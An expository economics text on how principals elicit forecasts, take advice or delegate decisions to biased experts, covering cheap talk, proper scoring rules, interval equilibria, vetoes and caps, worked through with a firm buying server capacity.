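# Paid Advice, Delegated Control and Forecasting: Telling Them Apart, Specifying Them and Paying for Them

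## Forecasts, advice and delegation: the basic terms

People often have to make decisions about matters that someone else understands better. An investor consults a financial adviser, and a head office relies on the manager who knows the local market. The decision-maker can buy a forecast, which is a probability for some event. They can buy advice, which is a report meant to change what they do, and keep the choice for themselves. Or they can delegate, which means letting the better-informed party choose. People confuse the three because the same expert could use the same knowledge in any of these arrangements.

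Suppose a firm must either migrate its ageing computer system to a new platform or patch it. Success, meaning a system that works a year from now, is worth 100 to the firm, and failure is worth 0. We ignore the costs of the two options for now. An outside specialist has examined the system and believes that migration would succeed with probability 0.6 and patching with probability 0.1. Given those beliefs, migration has an expected value of 60 and patching has an expected value of 10, so the firm ought to migrate, but only the specialist holds those beliefs.

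Suppose the firm buys a forecast of the probability that the system will be working in a year. If it has already signed the migration contract, the answer is 0.6, and the finance department can budget with that. If it has not yet decided, the answer depends on what the firm itself will do. A specialist who thinks the firm is equally likely to migrate or to patch should answer 0.35, halfway between 0.6 for migrating and 0.1 for patching. That forecast is honest, but it doesn't help the firm choose, because nobody can recover the two separate probabilities from it.

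Suppose instead that the firm buys advice. The specialist recommends migrating, estimates the probability of success at 0.6 if the firm migrates and 0.1 if it patches, and gives reasons. The two estimates are conditional predictions, meaning that each is the probability of an outcome given a certain action. The firm still makes the decision. It will probably migrate, but it may patch, perhaps because it knows something about next year's budget that the specialist doesn't.

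Under delegation, the firm authorizes the specialist to sign the order, and the specialist signs it, choosing migration. The specialist doesn't have to give the firm a report, and the firm may never learn either probability.

### Who knows what, and who wants what

The firm in the example is the principal, the party whose objective counts and who initially has the right to decide. The specialist is the adviser, whom papers also call the expert, the agent or the sender. The signal is the adviser's private information, which here is whatever the specialist found that led to 0.6 and 0.1.

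The objective is the criterion the principal uses to rank outcomes. It matters far more to advice than to forecasting, because an adviser needs to know what the firm wants before recommending migration, but a forecaster can give a probability of 0.6 without knowing it. If migration costs 55 more than patching, migration is worth 5 on balance and patching is still worth 10, so the specialist should recommend patching even though the probabilities have not changed.

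Bias is the gap between the action the adviser wants and the action the principal would want with the same information. A standard model, which *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) applies to retail finance, represents bias as a single number, b. The best action for the principal equals the state of the world, x, which lies between 0 and 1. Her payoff from action a is −(a − x)² and the adviser's is −(a − (x + b))², so the adviser's preferred action is always x + b. Ottaviani has in mind advisers who earn a commission on the sums their clients invest. If a client ought to put 40% of her savings into a fund and b is 0.1, the adviser would like her to put in 50%.

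When there are only two options, bias can go unnoticed. Suppose the specialist cares about the result exactly as the firm does, but also sells migration work and values the job at 20. At 0.6 for migration and 0.1 for patching, both still prefer migration. At 0.3 for migration and 0.4 for patching, the firm would want to patch (40 against 30) and the specialist would want to migrate (50 against 40). If the specialist says only "migrate", the firm cannot tell which of these situations it is in.

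How much the firm can learn then depends on what sort of message the specialist sends. Cheap talk consists of messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified. Sobel's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2007) give the formal condition that each party's payoff depends on the true state and the action, but not on the message. Sobel contrasts cheap talk with verifiable information, where the sender can send only true messages. For example, a specialist's remark that "in my experience these migrations go well" is cheap talk, while a server log that the firm can inspect is verifiable.

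A biased adviser would exaggerate if the principal believed everything he said, so a principal who understands this will not believe everything. In the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the adviser ends up reporting, in effect, only the range in which his information lies. Under some further assumptions, the principal does better as the two parties' preferences grow more alike. The entry on *Cheap Talk* in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* lists longer exchanges, more experts, and contracts with the expert as remedies. A contract can make the fee depend on what the adviser said and what happened afterwards, so that his advice directly affects his pay and is no longer cheap talk.

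### Paying for a forecast

The oldest contracts of this kind come from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau complained that scoring systems gave forecasters an incentive to "hedge" and to forecast something other than what they expected, since it is often easier to work out what will score well than what the weather will be. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score for probability forecasts that was meant to remove this incentive.

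One desirable property of such forecasts is calibration, which means that a share p of the events given probability p occur. Brier's paper includes a series of 85 rain forecasts that were not well calibrated. Rain followed on only half the occasions when the forecaster gave it a probability of 0.8 or above.

Useful forecasts must be calibrated and must also distinguish one occasion from another. Brier also tabulated ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who had given a 0.3 probability of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have shown when rain was more likely. On Brier's score, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, that forecaster gets 0.42. The actual forecasts, which did distinguish between occasions, got 0.19.

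For a single yes-or-no event, the same idea gives the quadratic rule. The forecaster reports a probability q and is paid −(q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is half of Brier's penalty with the sign reversed. Both signs are in use, so a reader has to check whether high or low scores are good (*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, 2025). The pay is never above zero, but the firm can add a fixed fee without changing anything that follows.

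Let the firm be committed to migrating, and let the specialist's true probability of success be p. With probability p the event happens and the pay is −(1 − q)²; otherwise it is −q². Expected pay is therefore

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The specialist controls only q, which appears only in the term −(q − p)². This term is largest, at zero, when q = p, so the specialist does best by reporting honestly. A misreport lowers the expected payoff by the square of its distance from p. If p = 0.6, an honest report brings −0.24 on average, reporting 0.9 to sound confident brings −0.33, and claiming certainty with a report of 1 brings −0.40.

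A payment formula with this property is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if a forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting the distribution she believes, and as strictly proper if no other report does as well. The difference matters in contracts because a flat fee, which pays the same whatever she reports, is proper but not strictly proper. In a classic 1971 paper, Leonard Savage treated scoring as a way to elicit a person's own probabilities on any subject, whereas Brier had been concerned with checking weather forecasts.

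Strictly proper rules also reward the specialist for gathering information. Suppose the specialist could run further tests before reporting, and these were equally likely to move the probability of success to 0.9 or to 0.3. An honest report would then have an expected score of −0.09 at 0.9 and −0.21 at 0.3, an average of −0.15, compared with −0.24 without the tests. If the firm pays 1,000 dollars per unit of score, the tests are worth 90 dollars to the specialist, who will run them if they cost less than that. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* develops this view of a score as an employment contract and concludes that the decision maker must know a good deal about the expert's costs to set the stakes correctly.

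The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the specialist cares only about expected pay. A risk-averse forecaster facing a yes-or-no event will report a probability closer to one half than the one they believe. The second, which matters more for advice, is that p does not depend on q. This was safe to assume because the firm had committed itself to migrating. If the firm uses the report to decide whether to migrate or patch, p is 0.6 or 0.1 depending on what the specialist writes, and the calculation no longer shows that honesty is best.

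### Telling the arrangements apart

Delegation has its own literature, which *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) traces to Bengt Holmström's 1984 work. In the usual formulation, given in *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), the principal commits to a set of decisions and the agent picks the one he likes best from it. So delegation need not be total. The firm could let the specialist choose any migration plan below a certain price, or any option that keeps the old system running for six months as a fallback.

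The principal faces a trade-off in choosing how wide to make the set. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) describes a local manager who sees market conditions that headquarters cannot. Narrow limits keep the manager from steering investment towards his own interests, but also from responding when market conditions justify something unusual. In Alonso and Matouschek's model, the principal can control the agent only through limits, because she cannot commit to payments that depend on what the agent does. Foerster and Habermacher (2025), by contrast, let the agent charge a fee or offer the principal a side payment.

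*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) distinguishes advice from delegated control and ordinary forecasting. The paper is a July 2026 preprint, mostly about systems in which language models help to read advisers' reports and settle their pay. In Della Penna's account, advice differs from delegated control because the principal may reject a recommendation, combine several reports, enforce constraints, or even choose partly at random to improve the advisers' incentives. It differs from ordinary forecasting because reports may contain proposals, evidence and causal claims (claims about what an action would bring about, not just what usually accompanies it) as well as conditional predictions, and the value of all this depends on the principal's objective. A calibrated probability is therefore not enough to make a report faithful.

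The distinction is a definition, and no theorem in the preprint establishes it. The fair test is whether it sorts real arrangements in a useful way. Della Penna's own example is, as it happens, also a system migration, and a messier one: several providers compete for the work, and the client cares about completion time, reliability, security risk, reversibility and cost. For someone with a contract like that on the desk, the distinction comes down to four questions:

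1. Who takes the final action?
2. May that party depart from the recommendation?
3. What must the message contain?
4. What event fixes the pay?

For the firm and its specialist the answers are these.

| | Forecast | Advice | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Final action** | The firm | The firm | The specialist |
| **Freedom to depart** | There is no recommendation | Yes | The specialist decides, within any limits the firm set beforehand |
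| **Message** | One probability that the system will be working in a year | A recommended option, the chance of success under each option, reasons | None needed |
| **Event that fixes the pay** | Whether the system is working in a year | Whatever the contract names, such as the result of the option taken or a later audit | Often none (a flat fee); otherwise the result of the project |

The answers to these questions sometimes conflict, and the question about departing from the recommendation causes the most difficulty. A right to refuse the recommendation makes a difference only in some cases. Ottaviani's model includes "naive" clients, who do whatever the adviser recommends. Formally they have bought advice, but Ottaviani rightly treats them as having delegated, since the adviser always gets the action he wants. A principal who always follows recommendations is not necessarily naive, however.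 *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) distinguishes communication from delegation by who makes the final decision, then shows that in its model the principal always does best by following the agent's recommendation, so the two perform equally well.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies a form of advice that could be mistaken for forecasting or delegation. A firm facing a strategic decision asks an expert to recommend an option and predict what will happen if the firm follows the recommendation. The firm follows it, observes the outcome, and pays the expert according to the prediction and the outcome. The payment cannot depend on how the rejected option would have turned out, because nobody observes that. On the four questions, this is advice, because the firm takes the action itself and the expert's message has to name an option. It resembles forecasting because the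 expert reports a probability that can be scored against an observed event, and it resembles delegation because the firm has chosen always to follow the recommendation. Someone who saw only the probability might use the quadratic rule, even though the expert's report determines which option's outcome the firm will observe.

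## Choosing between asking for advice and handing over the decision

A principal who keeps the decision loses information because a biased adviser distorts what he reports, while one who hands it over loses control because the adviser then acts on his own preferences. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between these two losses. Both can be calculated in the model that Sobel and Crawford introduced. In the standard version of that model, the principal would do better to let the adviser decide whenever the adviser's messages carry any information.

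### Why a biased adviser can only name a range

Suppose the firm has decided to migrate and must now choose how much server capacity to order. Capacity is measured as a fraction of the largest order the supplier can fill, so the right amount, x, lies between 0 and 1, and the firm considers every value equally likely. The specialist knows x but earns a commission, so he wants the firm to order x + b, where b is 0.1. Each side loses the square of the distance between the actual order and the order it wants.

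The specialist cannot credibly report x. If the firm ordered whatever he named, he would say 0.5 when the right amount was 0.4, and get the order he wanted. A firm that expected this would subtract 0.1 from every report, and he would then add 0.2. Any code that gives each x its own message fails for the same reason. A firm that can decode the message will order x, so the specialist gains by sending the message for x + 0.1.

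A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the specialist says only "low" or "high", where "low" means that x is below 0.3. The firm's best order is the middle of the reported range, so it orders 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A specialist who knows that x is 0.2 would like an order of 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is, he tells the truth rather than exaggerating. When x is 0.3, he wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two orders, so he doesn't care which message he sends. Above 0.3, he prefers to say "high".

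With more messages the same reasoning applies at every boundary. Let the specialist divide the line from 0 to 1 into N intervals and name the one that contains x. At a boundary, the order he wants must lie halfway between the midpoints of the two neighbouring intervals, and a little algebra shows that each interval must then be longer than the one below it by 4b. If the first interval has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals fit only if

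2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.1, at most two intervals fit. With b = 0.05, three fit, with lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. Once b reaches 0.25, not even two fit, so nothing the specialist says can inform the firm.

In an interval of length w, the average squared distance from the midpoint is w²/12. Averaging over all N intervals gives the firm's expected loss:

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the firm would lose if the intervals were all the same length, and the second is the extra loss because they are not. (Ottaviani prints the first term as 1/(12N), which is a slip. Intervals of 0.3 and 0.7 give a loss of (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031, which matches the formula with the square.)

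This formula favors advice because it assumes that the two parties use as many intervals as will fit. They could also settle on fewer, or the specialist could talk at random and the firm ignore him. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both parties prefer the largest number of intervals if they compare the possibilities before the specialist learns x. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that these interval equilibria exist and supplies a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

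### Why delegation usually does better

If the firm delegates completely, the specialist always orders x + b and the firm loses b². A firm that gets no information orders 0.5 and loses an average of 1/12, or about 0.083.

| Bias b | Intervals N | Loss with advice | Loss with full delegation | Loss with no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.083 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.083 |
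| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.0625 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

Subtracting b² from the loss with advice gives 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 4)/3, which is positive whenever N is at least 2. Full delegation therefore beats advice whenever advice is informative, as Ottaviani showed. When N is 1, delegation is better as long as b² is less than 1/12, which means b is below about 0.289. When b is between 0.25 and 0.289, the firm would not believe anything the specialist could tell it, but it should still let him decide.

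Delegation has its largest proportional advantage over advice when the bias is small. For small b, the loss is close to b/3 with advice and b² with delegation, so at b = 0.01 the loss with advice is 33 times as large. A specialist with that bias who places the order himself is off by 0.01 every time. If he advises the firm instead, the bias limits him to reporting which of seven intervals contains the right amount. The longest interval has a length of 0.26, so a firm that hears the top message can miss the right amount by as much as 0.13.

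The specialist prefers delegation too. He loses nothing when he places the order, but with advice he loses the same 0.031 as the firm, plus another 0.01 because the firm orders on average 0.1 less than he would like.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) established the general result that a principal would rather delegate to a better-informed agent than communicate with him, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty about the environment. With a uniform distribution, delegation is better at every level of bias that permits informative advice, but under more general distributions this is guaranteed only when the bias is small enough. Dessein also finds that giving control to an intermediary is sometimes best for the principal, and that keeping a veto usually makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

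### The role of commitment

A firm can gain by handing over a decision because, if it kept the decision, it could follow every recommendation but would not want to. Suppose the specialist recommends an order of 0.5 and the firm knows that he always adds 0.1. The firm can work out that the right order is 0.4, and would rather order that. The specialist foresees this, so he reveals less of what he knows. Ottaviani describes delegation as a simple and credible way for a principal to commit herself to actions that she will not like once she knows the facts. By delegating, the firm accepts an order that is slightly too large and in return gets one that depends on everything the specialist knows.

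Handing over the decision only works if the firm cannot take it back. Suppose the specialist places an order for 0.5, and the firm sees the paperwork and cancels a fifth of it. Next time he will order more. His order now serves only as advice, and the two are back in the advice game with its intervals. The firm has committed itself if the specialist has signing authority and it first sees the order when the servers arrive, but not if its finance director must countersign. *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment* starts from the observation that the power to transfer authority is rarely absolute in practice. A principal who delegates but routinely corrects the result should expect the losses in the advice column of the table.

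### When the adviser is unsure of his audience, or only sometimes biased

In the standard case the specialist knows that the firm will allow for his bias. Ottaviani also considers an adviser who cannot tell sophisticated clients from naive ones, who follow recommendations literally. Let p be the share of sophisticated clients. In one equilibrium, the adviser always announces x + b/(1 − p). If b is 0.1 and half the clients are naive, he announces x + 0.2. Naive clients then order 0.1 more than even he wants, which deters him from exaggerating further. A sophisticated client subtracts 0.2, learns x exactly and loses nothing, so she should ask for advice and keep the decision. Naive clients lose 0.04 each, so the average loss across all clients is 0.02, twice what it would be if everyone delegated.

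A few credulous listeners can thus make messages far more informative for everyone else. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that this partly explains why advice in their laboratory experiment conveyed more information than their model's pure-strategy equilibria predict.

They also point out that Dessein's result need not hold when the conflict depends on something only the adviser knows. In their set-up, a manager and a worker choose among three projects, A, B and C. In three of the four possible states they want the same project, and in the fourth the manager wants A and the worker wants C. Suppose the conflict state has a probability of 0.1 and the other three are equally likely. The worker can recommend the right project whenever the two agree, and falsely recommend C when they don't. A manager who hears "C" then puts the chance of conflict at one in four. With the payoffs in the experiment,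 she earns 77.5 on average by choosing C and at most 30 by choosing anything else. She therefore follows every recommendation, so advice does as well as full delegation.

Two other assumptions matter: that the adviser knows the state fully, and that the principal has no private information. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite work in which advice can beat delegation when either fails. The second will often fail in practice. The firm in the migration example may know something about next year's budget, and if it hands over the decision about the order without sharing this information, the decision won't take it into account.

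### When the adviser chooses what to learn

So far we have assumed that the specialist comes to the firm already informed. Often he still has to investigate, and what he investigates may depend on who will decide. Deimen and Szalay (2019), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, study an expert who can learn about both the action that is best for him and the action that is best for the decision-maker, which are correlated but not identical. An expert who has the right to decide learns what is best for himself and does it. If he only gives advice, the decision-maker discounts advice that rests on selfish research, which gives him a reason to investigate what matters to her too.

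*Information, Authority, and Communication in Organizations* (Deimen and Szalay, 2019) uses a closely related set-up in which the decision-maker's and the expert's ideal actions have the same average and the same variance. If the variance is 1, the correlation between the two actions is 0.8 and losses are squared as before, a decision-maker with no information loses 1 on average. If she delegates, the expert learns his own ideal action and takes it, which reduces her average loss to 2 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.4.

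Now suppose she keeps the decision. If the expert has studied only his own ideal action and recommends going 1 above the average, she will go up by only 0.8, her best estimate of what suits her. He wants the full 1, so he has a reason to exaggerate, and he can again credibly name only intervals. If he instead gathers information that is equally useful to both of them, her best response to his honest conclusion is to follow it exactly, so he has no reason to exaggerate. With the best information of this kind she loses 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, half of what she loses by delegating.

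The expert loses 0.2 as well, so he will choose balanced information only if he would lose more from selfish research. Selfish research lets him learn precisely what he wants, but much of what he learns gets lost in communication. Deimen and Szalay note that this communication loss is large when the distribution has fat tails, meaning extreme cases are relatively common. Their result that communication outperforms delegation therefore holds for a certain class of problems, and does not show that advice is better whenever experts do their own research.

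*Smooth, strategic communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2014) gives the example of a politician deciding whether to raise taxes. She and her expert both care about the cost of government debt and about employment, but they weigh the two differently. If the expert's research is balanced in the right way, she can follow his conclusion blindly. She still cannot trust his account of the reasons, because he would distort the separate findings to change how she weighed them. She should therefore ask only for his conclusion, despite the usual instinct to demand a full justification.

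Fat tails have the opposite effect when the adviser's information is fixed. In *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, the disagreement between expert and decision-maker grows with the size of the change that circumstances call for. Making extreme cases more common lowers only the payoff from advice, whereas stretching the whole distribution changes the payoffs from advice and delegation in the same proportion and so does not affect which is better. A principal who faces rare but very large surprises therefore has more reason to delegate to an adviser who already knows the answer, but possibly less reason if the adviser has yet to decide what to find out.

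How much research the agent does matters too, along with its direction. *Optimally Biased Expertise* begins with an example in which a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies. Everyone gets 1 if the policy is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the minister can learn which is right at a personal cost. A minister who is 90% sure can expect 0.9 without research, so research is worth at most 0.1 to him. It is worth up to 0.5 to a minister who thinks the odds are even. If research costs 0.3, a president who is herself 90% sure does better to appoint the undecided minister than one who shares her opinion, because only the undecided minister will do the research. In the full model, where the agent can choose exactly what kind of evidence to gather, the principal wants an agent who leans the same way as she does but less strongly. Their disagreement still distorts the final choice,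 but she accepts some distortion in exchange for more thorough research.

### When a better-informed agent is a worse one

Xu (2024) shows in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* that when there are only two options, the best-informed agent may not be the best one to delegate to. This differs from the standard case, in which the principal benefits from everything the agent knows. One of Xu's motivating cases is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm gives each report of maltreatment a risk score. If the score is above certain thresholds, the agency takes up the case automatically. Otherwise, a social worker sees the score and decides. The worker may know things that the algorithm doesn't, but he may also investigate too rarely because he bears the burden of investigating.

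To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agency loses 70 if it misses a case of danger and 30 if it investigates needlessly, so it wants to investigate whenever the probability of danger is above 0.3. The worker wants to investigate only above 0.5. The algorithm estimates the probability at 0.6. If the agency investigates on that estimate alone, its expected loss is 0.4 × 30, or 12. Before deciding, the worker will learn something that is equally likely to raise or lower the probability.

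| Probability of danger after the worker's own findings | What the worker does | Agency's expected cost if he decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 or 0.65 | Investigates either way | 12 |
| 0.4 or 0.8 | Investigates only at 0.8 | 17 |
| 0.2 or 1 | Investigates only at 1 | 7 |

The worker in the middle row knows more than the one in the top row but does more harm, because he has learned just enough to drop cases that the agency would still want to pursue. The worker in the bottom row knows enough that he and the agency agree whatever he finds. Xu proves that delegation strictly helps only in that last situation, where the agent's information could lead to either choice and the principal would make the same choice if she had it. A better-informed agent can hurt a principal who must delegate, but never one who is free to decide for herself, because she can decline to delegate. Xu applies this result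 to rules that require a human to have the final say over an algorithm.

Xu compares delegating with acting alone and does not consider asking the agent for advice. But in the bottom row the worker could just as well make a recommendation, since he would have no reason to lie and the agency would be glad to follow it. In the server example, delegation beat advice because it committed the firm to orders that were slightly too large. The principal in Xu's model never gains from such a commitment, because a wrong choice between two options can't be only slightly wrong. The table of losses for the uniform case is therefore a poor guide to a yes-or-no decision of this kind.

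### Handing over every decision

A principal who appoints a general manager hands over a whole range of decisions, many of which she cannot foresee. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask what would justify this, with the delegation of decisions to AI systems in mind. They first suppose that the agent shares the principal's objective and that only their beliefs differ. A theorem that they credit to Dorst and colleagues (2021) then gives the exact condition. The principal will prefer delegating to deciding alone in every possible decision problem if and only if she "totally trusts" the agent, which means that

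E[X | the agent's expectation of X is at least t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t. The outer expectation is the principal's own. If she learns that the agent expects a project to earn at least 50, she must herself expect it to earn at least 50, and the same must hold for every other quantity and number.

An overconfident specialist fails this test even if he is honest and useful. Suppose he gives half of all projects a 0.9 chance of success and the other half 0.1, but only 70% of the first group and 10% of the second succeed. A successful project is worth 100. If a project costs 50, the firm would decline it without him, because the overall chance of success is only 0.4. The specialist would accept the first group, and the firm would gain an average of 20 on each, so it should let him decide. If a project costs 80, he would still accept the first group, but the firm would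 lose an average of 10 on each, so it should not let him decide.

The condition is even harder to meet when the principal and agent have different objectives. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some structural assumptions, that universal delegation then requires the principal to agree with the agent's ranking of every pair of options once she has learned his beliefs and values. The server specialist with a bias of 0.1 would fail this test. Suppose the supplier offered only orders of 0.9 and 1. The specialist would choose the larger order whenever x was above 0.85, but the firm would want it only when x was above 0.95. On average, the firm would lose less by ordering 0.9 without asking anyone. Yet when every order size is available, the firm loses about a third as much on average by delegating to this specialist as by asking for his advice.

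For a particular kind of decision, the principal should delegate if she would lose less from the agent's mistakes than from her own. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she decides herself, she always opens it and loses an average of 1.67 from mistakes. Bob learns one value that the box doesn't contain, but his payoff is Alice's with either 4 added or 3 subtracted, with equal probability. She would lose an average of 1.75 from his mistakes, so she should slightly prefer to decide herself. If Bob had the same information but shared her payoffs, she would lose 1.33. An agent may also have opportunities that the principal lacks, and Herrmann and colleagues show that these can justify delegating to someone whose objectives differ considerably from hers.

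### A procedure

For a decision about an amount, such as a budget or a quantity, the comparison takes three steps.

1. Estimate the bias, in the units of the decision. Commission terms give a first indication. Past cases in which the right amount later became clear give a better one, provided that the adviser made the choice himself, since a recommendation may be exaggerated.
2. Estimate one's own uncertainty. The useful number is the standard deviation, roughly how far off the principal would typically be if she decided alone. For a range in which every value is equally likely, it is the width of the range divided by 3.5.
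3. Compare the two. With squared losses, deciding alone costs the square of the standard deviation and full delegation costs the square of the bias, whatever the distribution looks like. If the adviser is not fully informed, his own average squared error comes on top of the squared bias.

The principal should keep the decision if the bias is larger than the standard deviation, and should normally delegate if it is much smaller. Whether to delegate to a given adviser therefore depends on how much the principal already knows. The server specialist's bias is 0.1. For a firm that knows only that the right order lies between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.29, so it should delegate. For a firm whose usage records narrow the order to between 0.4 and 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.06, so it should choose 0.5 itself. It shouldn't expect to learn anything from the specialist's opinion, because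 in the uniform case cheap talk becomes worthless once the bias reaches 0.87 standard deviations.

A result in favour of delegation is worth rechecking if the adviser hasn't yet decided what to investigate, if the principal knows something relevant that he doesn't, or if the choice is between yes and no. The result also assumes that the principal won't override the adviser's decision when she can see that it is a little too high.

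## Rejecting, combining and constraining recommendations

A principal can also let the adviser propose an action and keep the right to refuse it, let him choose within limits, or collect proposals from several advisers and pick one. But an adviser who knows about these rights changes what he proposes. In the server example, a right of refusal can therefore leave the firm worse off than if it had let the specialist sign the order.

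### The right to reject

In the server example, the specialist wants 0.1 more than the right order x. Suppose the specialist proposes an amount that the firm must either accept unchanged or refuse. If the firm refuses, it repeats last year's order of 0.5.

When x is 0.5, last year's order is exactly right, but the specialist would like 0.6. A firm that knew he asks for 0.1 more than it needs would infer from a proposal of 0.6 that it needs 0.5, and would refuse. It would also refuse any other honest proposal between 0.5 and 0.7, because last year's order would be closer to what it needs. A specialist who wants a modest increase therefore has to settle for 0.5 or ask for more than he wants.

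In one equilibrium, 0.7 is the only proposal between 0.5 and 0.9 that the firm would accept. The specialist makes it whenever x is between 0.5 and 0.7. The firm can infer only that x is 0.6 on average, so it is just willing to accept. The specialist gets any order he wants below 0.5 or above 0.9. The firm loses 0.0113 on average, compared with 0.0100 if it had no veto. In a cruder equilibrium, the firm accepts no proposal between 0.5 and 0.9, and its average loss is 0.0153. Each gap of width g in the range of acceptable orders adds g³/12 to the firm's average loss.

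The firm never refuses a proposal in either equilibrium. All the harm comes from the threat of refusal, so someone who counted refusals would wrongly conclude that the veto made no difference.

This is why Dessein finds that a veto usually lowers the principal's payoff. The example also fits his exception for extreme conflicts. A firm with a veto can always fall back on 0.5, so its average loss never exceeds 0.083, whereas the loss from full delegation keeps growing with the bias.

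Hu and Lei (2022) review later work on Dessein's conclusion in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*. Marino (2007) reached the opposite conclusion, using different assumptions about preferences and about how likely each state is. In his model, a veto can be better even when the bias is small, because it deters the agent from proposing certain low-quality projects. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2018) strengthened Dessein's conclusion by working out the most informative equilibrium under a veto.

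### When the only choice is yes or no

A bank either grants a mortgage or refuses it, and the loan officer who forwards the application typically earns a reward if the bank grants it. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) study such binary decisions in *Accept or Reject?*. In their model, a project is good or bad, and rejecting it gives the principal and the agent nothing. Both lose the same amount from a bad project, but the agent gains more than the principal from a good one.

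Suppose a project is good with probability 0.4, and the firm gains 1 from a good project and loses 1 from a bad one. Without advice, the firm should reject the project. A division manager, who gains 2 rather than 1 from a good project, sees a signal s between 0 and 1 that is s/(1 − s) times as likely to come from a good project as from a bad one. The firm would like to accept projects with signals above 0.6. The manager wants to accept all those with signals above 0.43, so he recommends 82% of the good projects and 33% of the bad ones.

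The firm should follow him anyway. Doing so earns it 0.13 per project on average, the same as delegating the decision to him. It would earn 0.16 if it could see the signal itself and nothing if it ignored him. Garfagnini and colleagues prove that advice and delegation are equivalent whenever advice is informative. With these numbers, the equivalence holds until the manager's extra gain from a good project is five times the firm's own gain. Beyond that, the firm should reject every project, and delegating would be worse than keeping the decision.

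The veto does no harm here because the firm can only accept or reject a proposal, not scale it back, and accepting is better on average when the manager recommends it.

The right to reject becomes valuable when the principal has evidence of her own. Garfagnini and colleagues compare advice with a form of delegation in which she looks at her evidence first, decides alone if it is very bad or very good, and otherwise hands over the decision. She could get the same result by asking for a yes-or-no recommendation and following it only when her evidence falls between those extremes. Advice can therefore do at least as well as this form of delegation, and it does strictly better once the adviser can send a richer message for her to weigh against her own evidence. This matters, for example, to a journal editor who has read both the paper and the referee's report.

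Requiring both parties to vote yes does worse than either arrangement. The agent's yes takes effect only if the principal also votes yes, so he has less reason to be careful. The principal may even gain by committing to ignore some of what she knows, because an adviser who cannot rely on her to catch his mistakes applies a higher standard before recommending acceptance.

### Refusing at random

Some advisers want the same thing whatever the facts are. A salesman on commission may always prefer the larger sale, and if he can choose from a range, he will choose the top of it. Hu and Lei show that a principal can learn even from an adviser like this if she commits to using a veto at random.

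In their example, a policy maker can adopt a mild policy, adopt an aggressive one or change nothing. The mild policy is right in one of two equally likely situations, and the aggressive policy is right in the other. The policy maker gets 1 for the right policy, −3 for the wrong one and 0 for no change. The political adviser knows the situation, but his payoff doesn't depend on it. He gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 from no change. If he made the choice, he would always pick the aggressive policy, and the policy maker would average −1, which is worse than the 0 she gets by changing nothing.

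Now suppose she promises to approve every mild proposal and to toss a coin to decide on every aggressive one. Either proposal is then worth 1 to the adviser on average, so he has no reason to lie. If he proposes whatever suits the situation, she gets a payoff of 1 from the mild policy half of the time and from the aggressive policy a quarter of the time, for an average of 0.75. Hu and Lei prove that no other rule does better. In their general model, with a continuous range of options, the principal also vetoes more extreme proposals more often.

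This solution is fragile. The adviser tells the truth, but he is exactly indifferent between that and lying. If the aggressive policy were worth slightly more than 2 to him, he would always propose it, and the policy maker would average −0.5. If it were worth slightly less, he would always propose the mild policy, and she would average −1. She must also keep her promise to toss the coin. Once she believes his proposals, she would rather approve them all, and an adviser who expected that would go back to proposing the aggressive policy every time.

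### Limits on what the adviser may choose

Limits are simpler to operate. Let the specialist place the server order himself, but forbid him to order more than a cap c. He orders x + b whenever that is allowed, which means whenever x is below c − b. Otherwise he orders c. The firm loses b² in the first case and (c − x)² in the second, so its average loss is

b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. At that cap, the loss is

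b² − 4b³/3.

With b = 0.1, the best cap is 0.9, which reduces the loss from 0.0100 to 0.0087. The specialist hits the cap when x is above 0.8. He then has to order 0.9, which equals the average of x over that range.

| Bias b | Loss with full delegation | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Loss with no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0023 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.90 | 0.0087 | 0.083 |
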